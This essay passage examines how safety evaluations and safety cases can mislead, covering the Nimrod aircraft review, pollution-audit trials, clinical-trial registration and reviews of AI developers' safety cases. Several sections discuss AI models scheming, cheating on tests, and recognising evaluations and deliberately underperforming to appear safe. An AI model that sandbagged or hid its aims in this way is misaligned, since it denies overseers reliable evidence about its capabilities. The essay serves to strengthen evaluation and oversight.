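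Test results depend partly on the instructions given to the model. A researcher on CheatBench told IT Brew that plainly warning a model to do its own work can sometimes keep it from cheating. A tester who includes such a warning will probably measure a lower rate of cheating than one who doesn't, and both could call their setup realistic. Results also depend on how cheating is detected. NIST, the federal laboratory that tested Thermo-Lag, searched transcripts for cheating by AI agents and had people confirm each case it reported. It warned that its search tool may have missed some cases, so its figures describe what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

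Developers can also train for a test once they know what it looks like. Singh and colleagues measured this for Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. If the scenarios in a cheating test became familiar, training could likewise lower a model's cheating rate on the test without lowering it much elsewhere. A low rate may also mean that the model recognises the test. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.

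Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which gives it more independence than METR had in reviewing gpt-oss. But as a security company it benefits when customers worry about hazards, and it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models on the tracker. The results show no obvious favour to Nvidia, since one of its models did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3 percent of the time. An independent tester can also treat competitors unequally without intending to. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's votes, while the start-up Reka's never exceeded 3.3 percent. They thought such problems might have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies.

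## Reviews of finished safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI models

An outside tester can check a single score by repeating the test. A safety case combines many results into an argument, so its reviewers also have to judge whether the results support the conclusion and whether the authors left anything out. The best-known failure of such a review involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and both critics and defenders of safety cases still cite it.

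### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, run back into a bay beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the duct and the valve that released the fuel were both working as designed, and the crew had made no mistakes. Finding the danger therefore required examining the design rather than looking for broken parts, and the best opportunity to do so was the aircraft's safety case, written between 2001 and 2005.

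The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official investigation, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. According to his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30 percent "unclassified" (without a risk rating). Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both groups.

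The fatal hazard, H73, was on the list, but nobody had finished assessing it. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had not finished assessing. This was selective presentation, but it was much easier to detect than Arconic's, because the unfinished assessments were in reports the customer already had. The ministry's team did not read those reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable".

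The safety case also contained plain errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority lists.

| According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the bay would detect and put out a fire | The bay had neither kind of equipment |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
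| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

All four errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. That pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the manual lists failings connected with the fire, and an error that exaggerated the danger would probably not appear there. But Haddon-Cave had other evidence of bias. He found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of documenting what everybody thought they knew.

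Thirty years of flying was poor evidence about this hazard. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in three stages, the last of which was a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. Nimrods had therefore flown with the full combination for only about 16 years when the safety case was finished. The record also included the loss of an aircraft to a fire that the crew could not put out, although that fire had a different cause. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

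People who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of the errors in the table. Operators at the Nimrod's base in Scotland did not know that the original safety case existed, and it could be read in full only at one computer terminal at a BAE site. In a speech eight years after his report, Haddon-Cave (2017) still complained about audits that looked only at process and about "prior assumptions of safety". He had wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind their authors to look for risks. The name did not catch on, even with the Military Aviation Authority, whose manual quotes him at length.

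### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks there are problems with the safety case method itself as well as with how people use it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Someone writing such an argument starts with the conclusion and so risks confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one believes and pass over evidence against it.

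*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) groups this criticism with two others that Leveson and Haddon-Cave share: engineers write safety cases after the design is finished, and they treat them as paperwork. Writing the case late makes the bias worse, because an author who finds a serious danger in a finished design has to ask for an expensive redesign or for limits on how people may use the system. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a third option, which he called the "apologetic safety case". The author gathers whatever evidence is available and argues that the system doesn't quite work as intended, but that this is acceptable.

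Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend safety cases, accept in *Safety Cases* that confirmation bias is a credible risk, though they think some of Leveson's criticisms start from false premises. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, saying researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

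*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a more sceptical reply posted to a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014, points out that a system can be safe even if the argument for it is badly flawed. It also separates the claim that people wrongly accept unsafe systems more often under safety cases than under rules that prescribe specific precautions from the claim that confirmation bias is the reason. The writer was willing to consider the first claim but objected to using the psychological term to explain it.

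Settling the first claim would require comparing error rates under the two kinds of regulation. The Nimrod accident is a single case, and it is consistent with both positions. Defenders of safety cases can cite Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. Leveson's supporters can reply that three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case for four years without preparing it properly, so a method that needs so much care is an unreliable safeguard.

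Confirmation bias also needs a different remedy from the concealment that the Grenfell investigators found. Full disclosure would have exposed Arconic's bad result, but it can't reveal evidence that an author never looked for. A reviewer who compares that author's full testing history with the published record will find no difference, because both are one-sided in the same way.

### Searching for counter-evidence

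The Ministry of Defence's own safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, addresses this by asking contractors to try to refute their safety case throughout the system's life. They are supposed to search for counter-evidence, which is evidence that could undermine an already accepted argument, and to record and act on what they find. But a reviewer still can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a half-hearted one unless the contractor also describes where it looked.

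Hawkins proposes a six-stage method in which the writer of a safety case stops after each layer of the argument to look for challenges before adding the next. In his insulin pump example, the writer proposes that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and supports this with claims about three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The writer then treats these claims as proposals and asks what would count against each one. Independent reviewers examine the argument later, possibly several times. Hawkins argues that engineers need this kind of process more than they need new diagrams or software. His example shows how the method works, but testing whether it reduces bias would require a trial with real safety-case writers.

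In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) are stricter and want safety case authors to record every defeater, a doubt or counter-argument that would undermine a step in the case if it stood. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, such as evidence that a supposedly impossible failure has already happened. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For instance, engineers may have checked their method of judging test results on the previous version of a system, which had slightly different requirements. Even if they did the check well, it may be worthless for the requirements that changed. An AI developer who relies on tests of an earlier checkpoint has the same problem.

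Bloomfield and Rushby also propose measuring evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe takes the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and divides by the sum of the two. The result is close to 1 for decisive evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for counter-evidence. Suppose, as before, that a safe product passes a test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent of the time. A pass on the only try scores (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. A pass reported as the best of five tries, with the other four hidden, scores about 0.09. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula, because people can only guess the probabilities, but they think the comparison is worth making even in words.

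One of their examples is about selective presentation. An analyst cites a report that a system "passed N tests" to show that it is reliable. The analyst then asks whether an unreliable system could have done the same, and realises that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. The analyst therefore has to change the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". To claim "no other failures", the analyst has to account for the full testing history, and a reviewer can ask for evidence that there were none.

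Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. This team has an easier job than the safety case's authors, because it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a completely independent team might raise irrelevant objections. They also worry about excessive caution, which leads authors to pile up unnecessary evidence and can lead reviewers to reject good systems.

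Engineers can also be selective about which defeaters they record. They could answer twenty weak objections and leave out the one that has no good answer. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, and it warns that this leaves room to game an audit and project false confidence. It proposes a standard card for each defeater with 16 kinds of information, including who found it and how, why it was dismissed and what risk remains. For the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, for example, the card would record the objection that the wind may be much rougher higher up.

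The cards would also preserve rejected objections, which Gohar and colleagues think can be as informative as accepted ones. If an author dismissed a doubt without giving a reason, a reviewer could see that and start there. But reviewers still wouldn't see objections that nobody wrote down, and so far the researchers have applied the cards to only two example systems.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

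In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind made an inability argument in two steps. It first argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in, to cause severe harm. It then cited tests indicating that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

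*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers and DeepMind had little other contact. Bloomfield is one of the two people who devised Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method.

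The reviewers judged each set of results by asking whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. The stealth tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The situational awareness results likewise gave moderate support to a claim about the test suite and weak support to the claim about deployment. The weaker ratings are the relevant ones because the safety case is about deployment.

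Barrett and colleagues also doubted the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples, only a short analogy with human staff. They offered two counter-examples in which nobody needed stealth to cause harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes.

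The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital lost about $460 million, less than half the threshold. Both events were accidents. They show that somebody can do great damage through one ordinary mistake, which undermines the premise about employees, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model acting deliberately would escape notice.

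Much of the difficulty came from missing definitions. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" included the tools and memory it would have when in use. "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind's teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and the two carry very different risks. The main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, was also broader than the text around it, which mostly discussed harm through scheming.

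It was also unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to make a decision. Google cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's safety framework later described this part of the company's approach as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues applied the standard they would expect for a deployment decision. If DeepMind intended the paper only as research, many of their criticisms concern things the paper was never meant to provide. Barrett and colleagues also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind, and they praise the company for publishing its argument and tests and for listing some of the argument's defeaters.

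They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, to offset the authors' bias. That is a sensible division of labour, but people looking for flaws will find them, and the mailing-list writer's warning applies here too. The review showed that the argument did not establish safety at the level of confidence a serious deployment would need, but it did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

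The review's timing made it less useful for decisions about the model. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors within about four months, but the review is dated 27 April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, including that the case was incomplete. They write that with closer contact they could have sent it back early and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. A developer could get a good deal of useful criticism before a release from such a first reading.

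### When a model may recognise the test

One of the reviewers' objections would remain even if a developer disclosed everything. DeepMind's safety case depends on low scores, but a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind offered no proof that this had not happened.

A low score on a test for a dangerous ability can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test and deliberately scored low. Suppose that a model without the ability always scores low, and that a model with the ability scores low only 10 percent of the time. A low score is then ten times as likely from a model without the ability. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model with the ability recognises the test and deliberately scores low. It will score low 55 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and the ratio falls from 10 to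 about 1.8. More tests of the same kind hardly help if a model that recognises one would recognise them all, because the ratio can never rise above 2, however many low scores the developer collects.

DeepMind partly addressed the risk of a model deliberately underperforming on tests by also testing situational awareness, since a model that doesn't know its circumstances is unlikely to know that it is being tested. But a model that was aware enough could underperform on the awareness tests too. The reviewers thought these tests were narrow and supported only a claim about the specific behaviours they measured. These limitations matter more as models improve, because developers want their models to understand their surroundings, which makes them more useful.

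It is probably too much to ask developers to prove that a model never holds back, since no behavioural test can show this. It would be fairer to ask them how likely they think it is that it does, and what they did to check, so that readers can judge how far to discount low scores. Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment. They also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power.

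### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Barrett and colleagues describe METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the work closest to their own. They say a main difference is that they had only limited contact with the developer. METR, the non-profit that had examined OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, published its reviews in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Its reviewers could read text that Anthropic had removed from the public versions, and they judged the redactions against four criteria. They asked the company more than two dozen questions and learned some relevant facts only in private.

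Someone with this kind of access can read a blacked-out paragraph and say whether it contains a security detail or an embarrassing result, which readers of the public report cannot tell. This is considerably better than California's rule, under which the developer itself describes and justifies what it removed.

But a redaction is a gap in something the developer wrote, and METR did not review whether the information METR received privately should have been in the report. Suppose a developer knows of twelve incidents that bear on a model's safety. It describes eight in its report and redacts two of those. It tells the reviewers about two more when they ask, and never mentions the last two. The reviewers may correctly approve both redactions. The public then reads about six incidents and sees two marked gaps, and nothing in the report suggests that four more exist. The reviewers know about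 two of these four, but the public will learn of them only if the reviewers are free to disclose them and choose to.

Reviewers who approve a report's redactions are judging that the developer had good reasons for withholding what it marked as redacted, not that the report is complete. To judge completeness, they would have to compare everything they learned in private with the published text and say whether the difference would change a reader's mind. They could do this without revealing secrets, for instance by stating that they knew of further evidence that made the risk look somewhat higher.

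Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers who withhold evidence for security or commercial reasons state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Readers of the safety case would then at least know which steps depended on unpublished evidence.

Reviewers can find omissions by asking questions, but only on subjects they think to raise. This is true even when a company answers two dozen questions honestly, which is far more cooperation than Arconic gave the British Board of Agrément. Asking for a complete list of tests and incidents would make reviewers less dependent on guessing what might be missing.

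### Silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of 2026 covered several developers. Companies could ask for redactions, but none could veto the report. They also had a right of "silent exit", which let them withdraw without METR telling the public that they had taken part. The published report sometimes left out unflattering claims about the companies that stayed.

When companies can leave a review silently, the report can distort the picture of an industry even if every published finding is accurate. Suppose ten companies join a review and the reviewers find serious problems at four. If two of those four withdraw, the report will cover eight companies, two with serious problems, and a reader will put the rate at 25 percent instead of 40. The Challenger analysis had a similar gap, though it left out the undamaged flights rather than the bad results.

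If a company went through only one review, its favourable report is as strong as it would have been without the right to leave, even if the company would have left after a bad review. The same is true of a door maker that tests once and would have hidden a failure. The report is weaker if a company can go through several reviews and stay for the best one, or if the reviewers soften a finding to stop it from leaving. A company with no veto over the report could still have considerable influence over the part about itself, depending on how late it may withdraw.

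If exits were public, readers could draw conclusions from them, as buyers do from a seller's silence in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument. When companies can leave without an announcement, readers can't tell a company that left from one that was never invited or that declined for some ordinary reason. Dye found that bad news can stay hidden under this condition.

There is still a reasonable case for silent exit. Companies take part voluntarily, and some might refuse to open their files if they could not withdraw quietly. The public may learn more from a review with some selection in it than from no review. METR disclosed the terms, so a careful reader can allow for them. Readers could do this more easily if reviewers also published how many companies had begun the process, but with only a handful of frontier developers, that number might reveal which one left.

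METR's earlier reviews started from a report that Anthropic had written, but its later inquiry into an incident at the company started from the incident itself. Starting from an incident makes it harder for a developer to steer attention away from an awkward subject, although outsiders can investigate only the incidents they hear about.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If those reviewers examine the safety case, it will have a definite role in a decision and come early enough to stop the model's use or release. Barrett and colleagues could not establish that DeepMind's had such a role. Whether the safety case helps people outside OpenAI depends on who may read it and the objections to it, and on whether those readers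 can report an objection that the company overruled.

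## Experiments on disclosure rules and auditors

METR's reviews of the pre-release reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI conducted themselves have no comparison group, so we cannot tell what either company would have reported without METR's involvement. To measure the effect of a safeguard, researchers have to apply it to some reports and not to others, preferably at random. They have done this with pollution audits in India and peer review at medical journals, and they have used a laboratory game to study how people react to nondisclosure. The best-known evidence on pre-registration (recording a test and its planned analysis before the result is known) comes from a weaker design, a comparison of trials before and after 2000.

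### Whether readers distrust silence

If buyers always treated silence as a bad sign, sellers would end up revealing all but their worst results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number, and the sender did better when the guess was high.

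Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender said nothing. Senders foresaw this mistake and took advantage of it. When Jin and colleagues asked the players what they expected, senders were right on average about how receivers would react, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations.

An invented example shows how a small mistake by receivers can lead senders to hide a number they would otherwise reveal. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and senders hide every 1 and 2, so the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guess 1.5 when they hear nothing, a sender with a 2 should reveal it, and only the 1s stay hidden. If receivers guess 2.5, which is one point too high, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it.

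Receivers in the game knew that the sender had something to disclose, unlike the buyers in Dye's model. Readers of a system card usually don't know whether the developer ran a test that the card leaves out, so they have even less reason to be suspicious than the receivers did.

Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, so people can probably learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. Arconic's customers could not learn this way, because the cassette result became widely known only after the Grenfell fire. Having few AI developers in a market helps, because readers deal with the same companies with every new model. But readers will learn from this only if withheld results regularly come out later, for example through outside re-tests, and if they have a list of the tests they should expect.

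### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Rules already existed to keep auditors honest: the regulator recertified them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. Even so, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000.

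*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state regulator at 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings were. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and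 the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particulates that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
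| Passes in auditors' reports beyond those in the repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in smoke. In the repeat readings, 59 percent were over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not, so the cluster did not come from plants cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires. The repeat readings also included more very low values than the auditors had reported. This would be expected if auditors wrote down safe-looking figures without measuring, because they would miss the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

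The new system removed about 80 percent of the false passes. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants under the new one. So the improvement came from changing the terms of the work, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

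The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which risked the most severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed what plants did only where a bad result had serious consequences. An accurate report on a dangerous AI model would likewise do little if nobody was prepared to delay the release.

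#### What the trial leaves open

The researchers introduced the measures as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one alone. They also expected the measures to depend on each other. Auditors could simply pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and checks would have less effect if plants could still reward leniency with future business.

Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the bonus began everywhere at once, so this estimate depends on how the researchers modelled the earlier trend. The 80 percent reduction in false passes comes from the end of the second year, when all four measures were in force, so a regulator who adopted only random assignment would have no good reason to expect the same result.

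Much of the misconduct in Gujarat was also closer to fabrication than to selective presentation, since auditors reported readings that they had not taken or had altered. The selective part was the plant's choice of a lenient auditor, which the reform addressed. Independent auditors made the reports more accurate but did not fix the problem of missing ones. Roughly 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and Duflo and colleagues saw signs that under the old system these included especially dirty plants.

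#### Few developers and few evaluators

Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial. If only three organisations were qualified to test frontier AI models, random assignment would give a developer a one-in-three chance of drawing the same evaluator next time, and each evaluator would expect to deal with every developer for years. It would still stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but an evaluator that also sold consultancy to developers, or relied on their goodwill for early access, would have other reasons to please them. For the Gujarat result to apply, the central pool would have to replace that income, and developers could not be allowed to refuse an evaluator or limit what it sees.

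Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can help because a large auditor has more reputation to lose, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This seems sensible for evaluators who have to learn a developer's internal tools.

Repeat measurements are harder to transfer to AI. The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, on factories that had changed little in ten days. An AI developer would have to keep the exact checkpoint available, and someone would have to find a second team able to test it. Unannounced visits also prevented plants from cleaning up beforehand, as they could for a scheduled audit, but a model that can recognise a test may recognise the repeat just as easily.

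The bonus could even do harm in a test for dangerous capabilities. If the evaluator and the second team both used weak prompts, they would agree on a score that was too low, and the evaluator would be paid for accuracy. If only the evaluator found a better prompt, the higher score would look inaccurate. Rewarding the highest score that another team could reproduce would be safer.

There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat trial by dividing companies into two large groups, but researchers could randomise tests instead. If a developer planned 60 tests, an outside body could pick 30 at random, announce that a second team would repeat them, and later have some of the others repeated without announcing it. If the developer's scores were closer to the second team's on the announced tests than on the unannounced ones, the prospect of a check had probably made its reporting more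 accurate.

### Registering the plan before the result

A drug trial may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit on each outcome, it has a 22 percent chance of doing so on at least one of ten independent outcomes. Registration requires researchers to name the main outcome in advance, so they cannot later choose one that showed a benefit by chance.

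Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

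The best evidence that registration caused the drop is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57 percent.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in good results. The later trials did not compare treatments against tougher alternatives, since about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have produced more good results. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to rule out, because they leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in designing and running nearly 80 percent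 of the later trials, far more than before. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change.

They are right to be cautious, because registration and date coincide perfectly in their sample. They also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, even if the trial was already under way. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then, so registration cannot have fixed those trials' main outcomes at the start. It could still have stopped researchers from changing an outcome at the end, if they registered before seeing the results.

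The 57 and 8 percent success rates are also unreliable guides to how often a large trial should succeed. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 percent, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The heart trials after 2000 succeeded less often, which suggests that something besides honest reporting kept their success rate low.

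#### How often researchers still switch outcomes

Many researchers publish different outcomes from the ones they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviews 89 articles that compared registrations with publications, nearly all in medicine. It estimates that 29 to 37 percent of studies have a discrepancy in a main outcome and 50 to 75 percent in a secondary one. These figures overstate how often researchers hide changes, because they include changes that researchers openly declared and studies that they registered late. The rates also varied so much between articles that another such article could plausibly find anything from 10 to 68 percent.

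Late registration does not fully explain the problem. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 389 trials with a clear main outcome registered in advance, and 130 of them (33 percent) had changed at least one. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers stomach, bowel and liver research, 76 of 285 trials had a major discrepancy, most often a different time of measurement. This kind of change is fairly mild, but it can matter because a researcher who can choose between results at three months and at six has two chances of success.

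The evidence that outcome switching favours positive results is less clear. Of 101 colorectal cancer trials in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 had switched a main outcome, and none of the published articles mentioned the switch. The reviewers could judge the effect of 16 switches, 6 of which favoured a significant result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2024 study of stroke trials that found a more suspicious pattern, in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

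#### Trying to enforce the plan

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the standard, and the published reports contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new. Most of the violations concerned secondary or added outcomes, but 13 trials left out a planned main outcome.

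Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Anyone could have compared the plans with the results, but the journals that had promised to uphold the standard often would not correct the record.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier intervention in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. Thirteen journals began, in random order, to give peer reviewers a sheet with each trial's registered main outcome. The journals published 173 of the 419 manuscripts in the study. The published outcome matched a clear outcome registered in advance in 38 percent of trials without the sheet and 40 percent with it. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect of the sheet was a 6-point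 decrease in the match rate, with a margin of error from a 27-point decrease to a 15-point increase. The study found no sign of a large benefit, but it may have missed a modest one.

Jones and colleagues gave reviewers the information without appointing anyone to check it. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a more direct approach, which gave journals an extra reviewer whose only job was to compare the manuscript with its registration. Authors addressed most of these reviewers' comments. The project covered only 21 manuscripts and had no comparison group, so it shows that journals can use such reviewers but not how much switching they would prevent.

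#### Registering AI tests

Comparing reports with registered plans would be much easier for a few AI developers than for thousands of drug trials. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, so a small team could check every major system card against its plan. As METR suggested for OpenAI's thresholds, the plan would have to be published, or at least shared with a reviewer, before testing began. The reviewer would also need the right to publish a mismatch without the developer's consent.

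The content of the plan matters more than in medicine. A drug company that registers a badly designed trial risks missing a benefit it wants to find, whereas an AI developer that registers a weak test for a dangerous capability can follow the plan exactly and get the low score it wants. The plan would therefore have to specify how testers will elicit the capability, as well as what score would count as dangerous. Testers often learn better elicitation methods as they work, so they should be free to add effort as long as they declare the change.

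Registration also relies on the test being slow or expensive. A drug company can hardly run a five-year heart trial in secret, look at the result and then register the same trial as new. But an AI developer could privately test a model on a set of biology questions in an afternoon, try several settings, and register the one that gave the lowest score. To prevent this, an outside evaluator would have to withhold the questions until the developer had filed the plan, or a reviewer would have to check the developer's logs for earlier runs.

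## Which engineering safeguards carry over to AI evaluation

Engineering regulators designed most of their safeguards for tests that are slow, expensive and few. A fire test on a wall leaves invoices, witnesses and a ruined specimen, so an investigator can usually find out that it took place. An AI developer can repeat a test thousands of times on a model that changes from week to week, and each run leaves only files that the developer controls. Some safeguards become cheaper because computers keep records at almost no cost, but those that rely on tests being hard to hide become weaker.

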